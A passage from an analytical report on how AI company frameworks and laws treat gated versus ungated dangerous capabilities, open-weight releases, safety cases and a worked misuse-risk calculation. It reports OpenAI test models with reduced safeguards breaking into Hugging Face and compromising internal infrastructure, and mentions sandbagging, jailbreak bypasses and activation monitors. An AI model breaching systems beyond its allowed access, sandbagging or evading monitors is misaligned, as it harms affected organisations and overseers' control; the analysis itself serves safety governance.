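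When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology, but someone who downloads the weights loses this improvement. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) notes that FAR.AI had also called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle in an earlier test.

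Concordia tested through an API, so its capability scores reflect what a downloader gets before retraining the weights. The scores are a lower bound on the capability someone could get by retraining. OpenAI's study of gpt-oss was designed to estimate that retrained capability.

### Leaving hacking out of the training data

Two other Chinese companies tried to weaken the ability itself before release. In October 2026, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by November 4. The company said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and reinforcement-learning exercises while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, and a similar version without these measures scored 90.5%, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

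The reduction is 9.5 points, or about a tenth of the unrestricted score. The gate in the running example stops 87.5%, so by that measure it is far more effective. But Moonshot's reduction is in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets a version that scores 81.0, whatever program they use to run it. This can make a small reduction more valuable than a large one that applies only on the developer's server.

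A model that scores 81.0% clearly still has hacking capability, probably in part because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. Filtering may work better for biology, where a model that has never read about a pathogen can't easily work out the facts from first principles.

The model's history is another possible reason. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers from the model's size and description that it has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in post-training, the later stages that turn a general text predictor into a useful assistant. If he is right, K3.1 Pro may have inherited whatever K3 learned about hacking from its original training data. Moonshot would then have kept the ability from growing in post-training without removing it, and the model would fall somewhere between the last two rows of the table that runs from gates to absence.

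Tencent released its AI model Hy4 on November 4. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company filtered material on developing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) from the training data, and limited the cybersecurity data to "defensive" content. According to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), this included finding software vulnerabilities and helping to fix them. Attackers also have to find a vulnerability before they can exploit it, so this training would cover part of their work.

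Tencent's own testers found no sign that Hy4 raised the risk of hacking or would make harmful biological experiments substantially easier. Stan reports that Tencent also worked with two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, to test the model before release. At launch, Tencent (2026) promised to publish the weights and system cards within days.

Neither set of results shows how easily someone could restore the missing ability. The natural test for K3.1 Pro would be to fine-tune it on cyber data until it matched the 90.5% version, and report how much data and computing power that took. A second fine-tuning run, on harmless code, would help show whether the ability had only been suppressed. Reports on the two launches mention no such tests. The government and Irregular assessments were of K3, before Moonshot made its changes, so they don't answer the question either.

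For now, the capability in Kimi K3.1 Pro is better described as "reduced" than "absent". Moonshot deserves credit for publishing a comparison between the released model and a version with the missing data restored, because it lets readers see how modest the reduction was. Hy4 is harder to classify without a similar comparison.

### What a release adds to existing open models

DeepSeek does not regard openness as a risk in itself. It argues in its policy that open weights speed up research, let outsiders inspect how a model behaves and allow organisations to keep their data on their own machines. Experiments on recovering suppressed abilities support the claim about research, because most of them used open models such as Llama and Qwen, and outsiders could not have edited the weights of a closed model.

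Open models also benefit people who defend computer systems. Moonshot argues that these models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Closed models are less dependable for this work because their gates can't easily distinguish defenders from attackers. An organisation that runs its own model doesn't have to apply for an exemption, and no supplier can withdraw the model during an incident.

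Attackers get the same freedom, so the balance depends partly on what they could already download. A developer can estimate a new model's contribution by subtraction:

contribution = best score from the new weights − best score from existing open weights

With the figures used above, the hypothetical model contributes 72 − 65, or 7 points. A developer that used the gated score would get 9 − 65 = −56 and conclude that publication could not help an attacker. The comparison only makes sense with the gates off and equal effort on both sides, since fine-tuning only the new model would exaggerate its contribution.

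This is a reasonable argument for releasing a model that adds little. It explains why OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models, and why publishing weights that contain a dangerous ability sometimes does little additional harm. Withholding the invented model would set attackers back by 7 points, but everyone else would go without a useful tool.

The argument that a release adds little becomes weaker when every developer uses it. Suppose the best open model scores 30 and each new release adds 7 points. After five releases the score is 65, above the threshold of 60, although every developer could truthfully say its own contribution was small. One way to notice this is to count the cumulative contribution, as DeepSeek's policy requires. Another is to set a fixed limit on the absolute score, which has the advantage that competitors can't move it.

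The strongest open model is a better baseline than the closed frontier for deciding whether to publish weights, because attackers can't download closed models. Moonshot said it aimed not to release open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Closed models set that frontier, and K3 was well below it. Yet K3.1 Pro outperformed K3 on Moonshot's own cyber test even after the filtering. A model can therefore meet Moonshot's aim and still give downloaders a more capable hacking tool than its predecessor.

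If another developer will make a dangerous ability freely available in a month, holding back one model gains defenders a month at most. Releasing the first open model to reach a new level matters more, because it ends whatever protection the gates on closed models were providing. Open models are four to seven months behind closed ones, so a closed developer that finds a new hacking ability behind its own gate can expect an ungated equivalent in about half a year. The people who have to patch the affected software need to hear about the ability well before then.

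## What company frameworks and laws say

A developer that finds a dangerous ability behind its gate has to check its own framework to learn which duties follow. For the invented model, which scores 72 without its gates and 9 with them, the answer depends on four points of wording:

- whether the threshold describes a model or a system
- whether evaluators have to switch the safeguards off
- at what stage the safeguards earn credit
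- whether publishing the weights changes anything

Anthropic and OpenAI have both rewritten their frameworks since 2023, and some of the changes directly concern gates. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, with a very different document. The latest version appears to be 3.4, in force since July 8, 2026. OpenAI has used version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* since April 2025, although it announced another rewrite in August 2026.

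### Models and systems in the thresholds

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic defines its main weapons threshold as "the ability to significantly help" people with basic technical training obtain and use such weapons. The definition doesn't specify whose ability this is, but elsewhere in the policy Anthropic compares the threshold with "the model's capabilities", so it means the model's. According to an appendix, evaluators estimate what attackers could achieve "with full model access" and compare it to what the same people could achieve using the online resources of 2023. They assume the attackers have money and up to a year, but start with no expertise.

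This is a form of uplift measured against a fixed 2023 baseline. A person who spends the year using the invented app but never gets past its gate does not have full access to the model in any ordinary sense, so the natural reading is that the 72 counts.

In version 3.4, Anthropic instead describes "AI systems with the ability to" give the same kind of help with chemical and biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues use "system" for a model together with its filters and interface. By that definition, the invented app is a system that scores 9, so someone could argue that it lacks the ability and falls below the threshold.

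The rest of the row weakens this argument. Next to the threshold, Anthropic lists its planned response, which includes classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. If those classifiers could take a system below the threshold, the row would stop applying as soon as Anthropic installed them, and so would the plan to maintain them. Anthropic also wants developers above the threshold to argue that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely through either use of their products or theft of the weights, which would give the thief the model without the classifiers.

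Anthropic also mixes the terms "system" and "model". Its threshold for novel weapons starts with "AI systems" but then defines what a well-resourced team could do "using the model". Its threshold for automated research depends on whether "our models" could replace the company's research staff. In these rows, "AI systems" probably means models, but that is an inference. A company that copied the wording without the surrounding table could take "AI systems" to mean something other than models.

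One row of version 3.4, on misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, does describe a system. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have some capacity for acting independently and deceptively. The same weights could meet this threshold inside an AI company's training operation and miss it in a recipe app. Anthropic heads the column "capability or usage threshold", and this threshold depends partly on usage. A developer can legitimately get below it by removing the model's access to sensitive assets, since access is part of the definition, but not by adding a monitor, since Anthropic lists monitoring among the responses.

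The red lines that DeepSeek takes from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory also depend on both the ability and the setting. xAI's old 1-in-20 rule was even closer to the system view.

OpenAI mostly defines its thresholds in terms of the model, but some also include the tools it uses. A model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help with creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. At the next level, "Critical", the biological threshold covers a model that can be connected to laboratory tools to complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention, and the cybersecurity threshold describes a "tool-augmented model".

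OpenAI thus counts additions that raise a model's score and leaves out those that lower it. Defenders of the system view object to this asymmetry. But OpenAI isn't strict about vocabulary, and elsewhere in the framework it refers to "covered systems" that cross a threshold. The word "system" in either company's documents is weak evidence of the system view, and how the company tests is better evidence.

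### Testing with the safeguards off

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had to test models without "safety mechanisms (such as harmlessness training) that could obscure these capabilities". Harmlessness training is only an example, so the phrase also covers a classifier or a steering step. At a minimum, Anthropic had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. It also had to check that a low score came from the model's own limits, not the design of the test, and a low score caused by a gate left on would fail that check.

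Anthropic had to treat a model as having passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. It expected that it might have to do this for a long time with models that had not been shown to be close to a threshold. A score measured with the gate in place would not help show that a model was far enough below, because it does not establish what the model can do without the gate.

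A strict rule does not guarantee thorough tests. In its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations in the policy's first year lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as taking the best of several answers or letting the model reason in writing first. It considered the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low. Anthropic also reports that one set of tests was not designed to establish the safety buffer the policy then required.

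Version 3.4 has no rule about switching off safeguards. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It promises to put significant effort into investigating "the case for risk", for example through capability evaluations, and to publish evidence about each model's abilities and behaviour in regular Risk Reports.

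Anthropic has kept testing without gates, as its work on Mythos 5 shows. The requirement to consider theft also partly implies a duty to do so, because nobody can use a score of 9 to estimate what a thief would gain. But testing only the gated product would have violated a specific sentence in the 2025 policy, whereas under the 2026 policy a critic would have to argue that such tests were inadequate.

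OpenAI sets out to measure "the full extent of model capabilities" and names three things that evaluators should use:

1. They should choose the system settings that give the highest capability.
2. They should use a version of the model with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals" on the tests, which may have to be a separate variant.
3. They should add the best available scaffolds, meaning software that gives the model tools and organises its work.

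OpenAI's instruction explicitly covers refusals. It doesn't say that evaluators should switch off a separate classifier, but that is a safe inference, because a classifier that blocks most of the questions would defeat the instruction's purpose. OpenAI also treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", which is more cautious than its later reference to an upper bound for GPT-5.6.

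The choice of version matters because OpenAI's decisions start with automated tests. OpenAI runs these on every covered model and sets an "indicative threshold" for each test in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If no score crosses its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks High capability and recommend nothing further. It can also ask for a "deep dive", such as expert testing or a laboratory study, or decide that the model has crossed the High capability threshold.

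Suppose the indicative threshold for the invented biology test is 60. A team that mistakenly ran the gated version would report a 9, and the group could close the matter quickly. If the team ran the ungated version and reported a 72, the group would have to consider all the evidence. It might still decide that the test exaggerated the danger, since OpenAI allows for "holistic judgment".

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were taking gates-off tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of policy proposals from October 2026, says the models had "reduced safeguards to allow for full testing of cyber risks" and also compromised part of the company's own research infrastructure. A framework that calls for such tests should therefore also specify how the model will be contained during them.

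### Where safeguards earn credit

Under version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic assessed capabilities and safeguards in separate documents. In a Capability Report, it had to argue that the model was far enough from a threshold. If it couldn't, it wrote a Safeguards Report on the protections that the threshold required. A gate belonged only in the Safeguards Report, where it could be central.

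The arrangements for emergencies confirm this. If a model needed stronger protections that were not ready, Anthropic could use interim measures, such as blocking responses or switching to a weaker model for a particular subject. If no interim measure was good enough, it would replace the model with one "that falls below the Capability Threshold". Anthropic therefore regarded a model with blocked responses as a protected model that was still above the threshold, and only a different model could be below it.

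OpenAI changed its position. In version 2's list of changes, it describes moving beyond "the flawed approach of re-running capability evaluations on the safeguarded model". Its objection is to using the re-run to test safeguards. The invented model would score 9 on a re-run whether its gate would hold for months against professionals or break in ten minutes, because the test includes no attempts to get past the gate.

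Version 2 replaces the re-run with evidence about each safeguard. Testers might record how much effort a successful attack took, how quickly the company repairs known jailbreaks, or how many accounts an attacker can open before anyone notices. The results go into a Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group weighs alongside the capability level, how harm could occur, and the risk that other companies' models already pose. OpenAI writes that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability".

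AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, credits the new version with clearer thinking about how evaluations and safeguards fit together. It also objects that OpenAI does not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the framework is weak as a commitment. That seems right, because a framework that treats a gate as a safeguard rather than as a missing capability must also specify how good the gate has to be. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and its leadership makes the final decision about what is sufficient.

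#### Unlearning and data filters

OpenAI's examples of safeguards include almost every method in the range from gating a capability to making it absent. OpenAI lists refusal training, activation steering, unlearning and training data filtering under the claim that users can't draw out a dangerous capability. The two-step procedure suits steering well because testers can switch steering off for the first step and assess it in the second.

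Unlearning is harder to handle because a variant with fewer refusals comes from the same weights, so the suppressed knowledge will normally stay suppressed. Suppose a developer uses unlearning to lower the invented model's ungated score from 72 to 30. The capability test then gives 30, which is below the threshold. If the developer also cites the unlearning in a Safeguards Report, it has counted the same protection twice, and nothing in the list prevents this.

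Fine-tuning would usually expose the suppression, as it did for Che and colleagues, but OpenAI's testing instructions mention fine-tuning only for models whose weights will be released. Evaluators of a closed model could follow the framework without ever trying it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was stricter, requiring researchers to consider fine-tuning for every model that needed a full assessment.

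The difficulty is smaller when a developer filters the training data. If a model never learned the subject, its low score is accurate, and the developer doesn't need separate credit for the filter.

#### What crossing a threshold costs the developer

Gating a capability does not help meet some requirements. OpenAI's framework calls for security controls, but not safeguards against misuse, when a model reaches the High level in AI self-improvement. For a model that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy similarly required stronger security and a written case about the risks of misaligned goals. A filter on users' questions would do little to meet either requirement.

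OpenAI must have safeguards during development for any model at its Critical level, whether or not it plans to release the model. A filter on the public app is irrelevant at that stage because the model has not been released.

The consequences set out in Anthropic's policy have become less automatic. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that the first version committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. Version 2.2 still required Anthropic to restrict deployment and further training if its safeguards fell short. Version 3.4 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that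 if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

Under version 3.4, Anthropic estimates the risk that remains "after accounting for our mitigations" rather than giving a pass or fail. It publishes the estimate in a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must also discuss whether the company believes its models have crossed the thresholds. Anthropic could therefore write that a model can help novices build a weapon but that the remaining risk is low, counting the gate only in the risk estimate.

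Anthropic also promises to keep its future practice in line with the safeguards it describes, or to track and report noteworthy departures. This is close to the commitment that the system view needs to answer the double-counting objection. But Anthropic might not report a gate's removal until months later.

Both companies' policies let them respond to competitors. OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's version 3.4 requires approval from the board and from its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, when comparisons with other companies play a major role in a decision to go ahead. In both cases the invented model still scores 72, and only the protection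 required at that score can change. Under DeepSeek's policy, by contrast, a competitor's release can move the model into a lower tier.

### Publishing the weights

OpenAI has the clearest rule. Its framework applies again when a change in how people can use a model, such as releasing the weights or enabling fine-tuning, makes the earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". A finding that the invented model is safe behind an API would therefore not apply if its weights were released. As expected access widens, the capability test also becomes more demanding, because evaluators should fine-tune the model.

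The rule can change a model's classification. The helpful-only version of the invented model scores 74, and modest fine-tuning brings it to 78. If the threshold were 76 instead of 60, OpenAI's procedure could put the model below the threshold as a closed product and above it as an open one. Under Anthropic's version 2.2, evaluators had to consider fine-tuning in both cases, so the model would be above the threshold either way.

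In version 2.2, publication mattered at the next step, where Anthropic warned that a model with public weights might fail the required attack tests. The warning also covered closed models if untrusted users could fine-tune them without moderation. Anthropic had to document how a model would meet the standard when a partner company hosted it with different safeguards. A model above the threshold would have had great difficulty meeting the standard with public weights, though version 2.2 did not prohibit publication outright.

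Version 3.4 has no rule about publishing model weights. It requires arguments about harm that people cause "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Someone who downloads published weights neither uses a product surface nor steals the weights, so the requirement, read literally, omits the easiest way to get the model without its gate.

This is almost certainly an oversight, or a sign that Anthropic didn't expect to publish the weights of such a model. It would make little sense to account for people who steal the weights but not for the many more who could download them if they were published. The stronger thresholds also mention "unauthorized access to or modification of models", but a download that the developer permits is hardly unauthorised. Adding a phrase to cover published weights would be worthwhile, because Anthropic offers the recommendations to the whole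 industry, including companies that do publish weights.

### Astra and the announced rewrite

In August 2026, OpenAI found that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in the company's framework, and it paused work on the model. On August 18, it announced that it was rewriting the framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company said that the document, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer suited the systems it was building.

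OpenAI also introduced classifiers that monitor the model's activations at every token during training and internal use. They are supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and they increase computing use by about 20%. The company made them mandatory for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as Sol, one of its 2026 models, and for all use of Astra with tools.

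The monitoring had not been running on the model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is the strongest practical argument for classifying a model by its full ability. A company decides which safeguards to switch on based on its estimate of that ability, so if the estimate is too low, safeguards that would have limited the damage stay off.

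On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The company wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This describes what the model could do under favourable conditions that an ordinary customer would not have. OpenAI then set out the stronger safeguards the model required and later released it as GPT-6 Astra.

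OpenAI still made this judgement under the existing framework, version 2. It does not appear to have published a rewritten one by early December 2026, so version 2 remains the best guide to its rules. The Astra decision exposes a weakness in one provision, which tells the company to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards but does not describe them. The new version will have to describe them, which will show how much a gate can contribute at that level.

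### How the laws relate to the frameworks

A company can satisfy its own framework and still have legal duties that use different definitions. GovAI notes that company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act), New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The companies keep the two sets of rules in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices fit SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It still bases its own decisions on the *Preparedness Framework*.

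In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, for harms such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It notes that laws such as SB 53 may define the term with specific thresholds, which it addresses elsewhere. The same gated capability could therefore fall under the law but not the policy, or the reverse, so anyone who describes a model as "below the threshold" needs to specify which threshold they mean.

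The EU code's chapter on safety and security comes closest to settling the question of gates, because it requires a margin for the possibility that people will circumvent safeguards or switch them off. A developer who relied only on the gated result of 9 would have no such margin, because that result assumes the gate always works. This implies that signatories need an estimate of what the model can do when the gate fails, even if they offer the model only through an app.

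But the margin applies to the judgement about acceptable risk. A developer could accept the duty to leave a margin and still insist that the capability is a property of the whole system, including the gate. It would then have to explain how large a margin it had left, which would be hard to do without running the model ungated.

### Steering inside published code

None of these texts has a clear rule for a steering gate that a developer builds into the model it publishes. Suppose the developer of the invented model writes the steering step into the code that comes with the weights, so the gate runs by default wherever the model does. Evaluators would then have to decide whether the gate is a safeguard around the model or part of it.

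The mathematics gives no clean answer. The gate subtracts αv from the activation whenever p(h) exceeds τ, which is the same as

h′ = h − αv · step(w·h + b − c), with c = ln(τ/(1 − τ))

Here step(z) is 1 if z is positive and 0 otherwise. If τ is 0.8, c is about 1.39, so the gate fires on a total of 2 and stays off at −2, as before. An ordinary layer of a language model contains thousands of small units that work similarly. Each one multiplies the activation by a list of numbers, sums the products, applies a simple function to the total, and adds a vector scaled by the result to the activation. A developer could store w, b, α and v in the weights file as one more unit. The gate would then literally be in the weights, although someone who knew where to look could quickly delete it.

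Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy handles this best. It would require evaluators to remove the added unit, wherever the developer had stored it, because the unit is a safety mechanism that could obscure a capability. Version 3.4 has no testing rule to apply, and the arguments it requires do not mention people who download the model.

OpenAI's wording supports both answers. OpenAI lists activation steering as a safeguard and wants its tests to approximate everything an adversary could extract, and an adversary with the weights could get a 72. But it specifically tells evaluators to use a version that rarely *refuses*. A steering vector might make the model vague or wrong about virology without making it refuse. Evaluators could then leave the vector in place, record a 9, and truthfully report a negligible refusal rate. Fine-tuning, which OpenAI expects before a release of weights, might undo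 the steering, but deleting the unit would be simpler and more reliable.

Deleting the gate clearly fits the framework's purpose better. A short addition would bring the wording into line with that purpose. For example, it could require evaluators to remove every component that serves to suppress the tested ability, if the expected adversary could remove it too.

The table separates what the companies state from what readers have to infer. "No rule" means the document does not address the point.

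| Question | Anthropic, version 2.2 (2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the threshold describe a model or a system? | Explicit: the model's capabilities count | Inference: "AI systems" means models in the weapons rows. Explicit: the high-stakes row also depends on use | Explicit: the model, with tools at the Critical level |
| Must safeguards be off during capability tests? | Explicit: yes | No rule. Inference: an argument about theft needs an ungated score | Explicit: refusals must be negligible. Inference: separate filters must be off |
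| Where do safeguards earn credit? | Explicit: in a separate safeguards assessment | Explicit: in the estimate of remaining risk | Explicit: in a Safeguards Report, separate from the capability decision |
| Does publishing the weights change the answer? | Explicit: the safeguards may be unable to pass. No rule on repeating the capability tests | No rule. Inference: the concern about theft applies with greater force | Explicit: it can reopen the assessment, and tests should include fine-tuning |
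| Does steering built into published code count as a safeguard to remove? | Inference: yes | No rule | Undecided: the purpose favours removal, but the instruction mentions only refusals |

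## How a safety case can rely on a gate

The invented model scores 72 without its gates, above the threshold of 60. Its developer wants to release an app in which the gate lowers the score to 9. To justify the release, the developer can write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how AI companies should use it. Engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they decommission the system.

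The developer could argue that the model cannot cause the harm, or it could admit that the model can and argue that safeguards keep people from using that ability. The score of 9 is not evidence that the model lacks the ability. It can support the safeguards argument, but only weakly by itself.

### The inability argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an inability argument for hacking. The team came from GovAI and from AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. Their argument has four steps:

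1. The developer lists risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, an AI model helps someone with technical training but no hacking experience to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure.
2. For each risk model, the developer picks proxy tasks, which are safe to run and go together with the real ability. Here they are capture-the-flag puzzles. The developer sets the pass mark by measuring how well people at different skill levels do without the model.
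3. Evaluators run the tasks and show that the model can't lift the attacker to the next skill level, in this case that of a cybersecurity apprentice.
4. If the model fails at the easiest risk models, the developer concludes that it is unlikely to enable harder ones.

Goemans and colleagues define inability as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". The gate is a safeguard, so a developer who enters the score of 9 at step 3 is using a result from the wrong test. The model scores 72 without the gate, so the inability argument fails at that step.

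Suppose instead that the model scored 50 without its gates. The developer could then attempt an inability case, but would have to show that the evaluators had not missed anything. Goemans and colleagues say they might have done so because they put too little effort into elicitation or because the model was sandbagging. They also attach "defeaters" to the argument, which are written statements of how a claim could turn out to be false. For example, a hostile government might use a private collection of software flaws to fine-tune the model better than the evaluators did. A lower pass mark helps allow for this. Commercial pressure to launch might also lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly at, and an outside check on the tasks helps guard against that.

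A sound inability argument covers more people than a safeguards argument. It applies to the app's users, employees and anyone who steals the model, as long as the evaluators allowed for fine-tuning. It can also cover a model that acts by itself, since *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes the claim as being about what the system could do even if it attempted serious harm. The argument doesn't depend on safeguards continuing to run, but better elicitation can overturn it. Goemans and colleagues note that a developer can't effectively take an open model offline, so an inability case for such a model needs more foresight.

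### The safeguards argument

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start from an assistant whose ungated version would give novices meaningful help with a large-scale harm. They state that an inability case is then unavailable. Their safeguards case rests on three claims:

- The assistant can raise the risk above the limit in only one way, by helping novices with one kind of harmful project.
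- While the safeguards stay on and the company follows its procedures, the risk from those projects stays below the limit.
- The safeguards will stay on, and keep working, for as long as the assistant is available.

Most of the evidence supports the middle claim. The developer pays a red team to attack the safeguards by trying to get answers to a set of harmful requests. Graders score each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the ungated model. The developer records how long each tester needed to get a given number of answers. To account for bans, another team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to the red team's total whenever the system would have banned someone.

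The gate enters the calculation as a delay:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre is a novice's chance of success after a given time without the safeguards, and p_post is the chance with them. Q is the number of requests the novice makes per day when nothing blocks them, r is the number of requests so far, and E(r) is the time spent getting r requests past the safeguards. Suppose a project takes 300 requests at 10 a day, so it lasts 30 days without a gate. If getting those requests past the gate takes another 60 days, the novice has the same chance of success after 90 days as they would have had after 30 without the gate.

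The delay helps because people give up. If half of all novices would work for 30 days but only one in a hundred would work for 90, the gate cuts the number who finish by a factor of 50.

In this argument, the score of 9 is evidence that people who ask plainly get very little. It is a useful check that the gate is on and covers the right subject. But, like the re-runs that OpenAI abandoned, it provides almost no information about E(r).

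A safeguards case also needs gates-off results in two places. The first is the curve p_pre, which describes the ungated assistant. The second is the claim that only one kind of project is dangerous, which is an inability claim about all the others. If the developer supported that claim with gated scores, it might overlook the model's skill at hacking. Its red team would then test the biology gate thoroughly but never check whether there was a working gate for computer crime.

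The claim that the safeguards will stay on has the weakest support. Clymer and colleagues rely on the company's own procedures and a judgement that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. That judgement doesn't cover theft of the weights. Leaving theft out was a reasonable simplification because the example covers only novices with less than $30,000, but a real case would need a separate argument about the security of the weights.

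Underestimating the model's ability does less damage to a safeguards argument than to an inability argument. If the true ungated score is 78 rather than 72, the gate still blocks most users. But an inability argument that rests on a score of 55 fails completely if the true score is 65.

### A worked example

A short sum shows how much of the risk a gate can remove:

R = s · Σ nᵢbᵢ

R is the expected number of harmful events the model adds per year. For each class of actor i, nᵢ is the number of serious attempts per year and bᵢ is the chance that an attempt gets past the gate. Having the ability raises the chance that an attempt causes harm by s. An attempt means a whole project lasting weeks, not a single prompt.

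Suppose users make 20 attempts a year and 2% of them get past the gate. Thieves make 0.05 attempts a year, or one every 20 years, and always get past the gate because they don't run it. With s = 0.01,

R = 0.01 × (20 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 1) = 0.0045

The table compares this with three other situations.

| Situation | Users' contribution | Thieves' contribution | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on, weights closed | 0.0040 | 0.0005 | 0.0045 |
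| No gate, weights closed | 0.2000 | 0.0005 | 0.2005 |
| Perfect gate, weights closed | 0 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Weights published, same number of attempts | 0.2000 | 0.0005 | 0.2005 |

With the gate, the model adds about one harmful event every 222 years. Without it, the figure is one every five years. Even a perfect gate leaves 0.0005, which the developer can reduce only by protecting the weights or by making the harm itself harder to carry out. If the developer publishes the weights, R returns to 0.2005 although nobody new has tried anything, and it would rise further if publication attracted more attempts. (In the last row, the would-be thieves simply download the model.)

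Now suppose the developer will accept at most 0.01 added events per year. The gated app passes and the ungated one is over the limit by a factor of 20. Solving for b gives the weakest gate that would still do:

0.01 × (20b + 0.05) = 0.01, so b = 0.0475

The safeguards argument therefore holds as long as fewer than about one in 21 attempts get past the gate. In this example, the developer can report the full 72 and still justify the release.

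### Where the sum could go wrong

Goemans and colleagues would probably distrust this calculation. They chose a qualitative limit on risk because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical one reliably, and that numbers would suggest more rigour than the evidence has. Clymer and colleagues think an uncertain model is generally better than none, but advise caution when the verdict depends on its details. Some results depend less on those details. For example, the gate lowers R by a factor of about 45 whatever the value of s, as long as s is the same for everyone.

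It may not be. Anyone who can steal the weights of a frontier model is probably more capable than the average user. If s were 0.1 for thieves, they would contribute 0.005, more than all the users combined. R would be 0.009, just under the limit, and even a perfect gate would remove less than half of it.

Establishing the value of b takes a lot of testing. Even if no test gets past the gate, the developer needs 149 independent tests to say with 95% confidence that b is no higher than 0.02. Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. At two weeks each, 149 attempts would take almost six years of work. The developer can shorten this by hiring testers who are much better than novices, and Clymer and colleagues require testers to be more competent on average than the attackers they stand in for. But the developer then relies on a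 judgement about how the two groups compare.

A value measured before release also goes out of date. Nor can a developer use the b measured for another company's gate, because AISI's experts and Anthropic's paid attackers needed very different amounts of time on different systems.

Nobody knows the number of attempts either. Most people who plan a serious crime don't announce it, and the few known cases are a poor basis for an estimate. R rises almost in proportion to the users' n, so it would be about 0.04 with 200 attempts instead of 20. Clymer and colleagues assume a fixed number of attempts spread evenly over the year, and they admit that some of their assumptions are false. They compensate by choosing values that overstate the danger, though they warn that too much caution leads to false alarms.

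#### When one bypass works for everyone

The attempts are also unlikely to succeed or fail independently. Two gates could both have an average b of 0.02, but differ in how their failures are distributed. At the first, each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting through. At the second, nobody gets through in 49 years out of 50, and in the remaining year someone publishes a bypass and everybody gets through. The expected harm is the same, because averages add in the same way whether or not the attempts are independent. But a red team that makes 100 attempts will probably get through the first gate at least once, and will usually fail every time at the second.

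Linked failures can also raise the average itself. A published bypass may attract people who would not otherwise have tried, so n and b rise together. Suppose that in nine years out of ten there are 15 attempts and b is 0.01, and in the tenth year there are 65 attempts and b is 0.11. The averages are still 20 and 0.02, but the average number of attempts that get through rises from 0.4 to 0.85 per year, and R doubles to 0.009.

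Fixing a bypass quickly limits how much it raises R. If there is a 10% chance each year that someone publishes a bypass that works for everyone, R rises from 0.0045 to about 0.024 when the bypass stays open all year, but only to about 0.006 when the developer closes it within a month.

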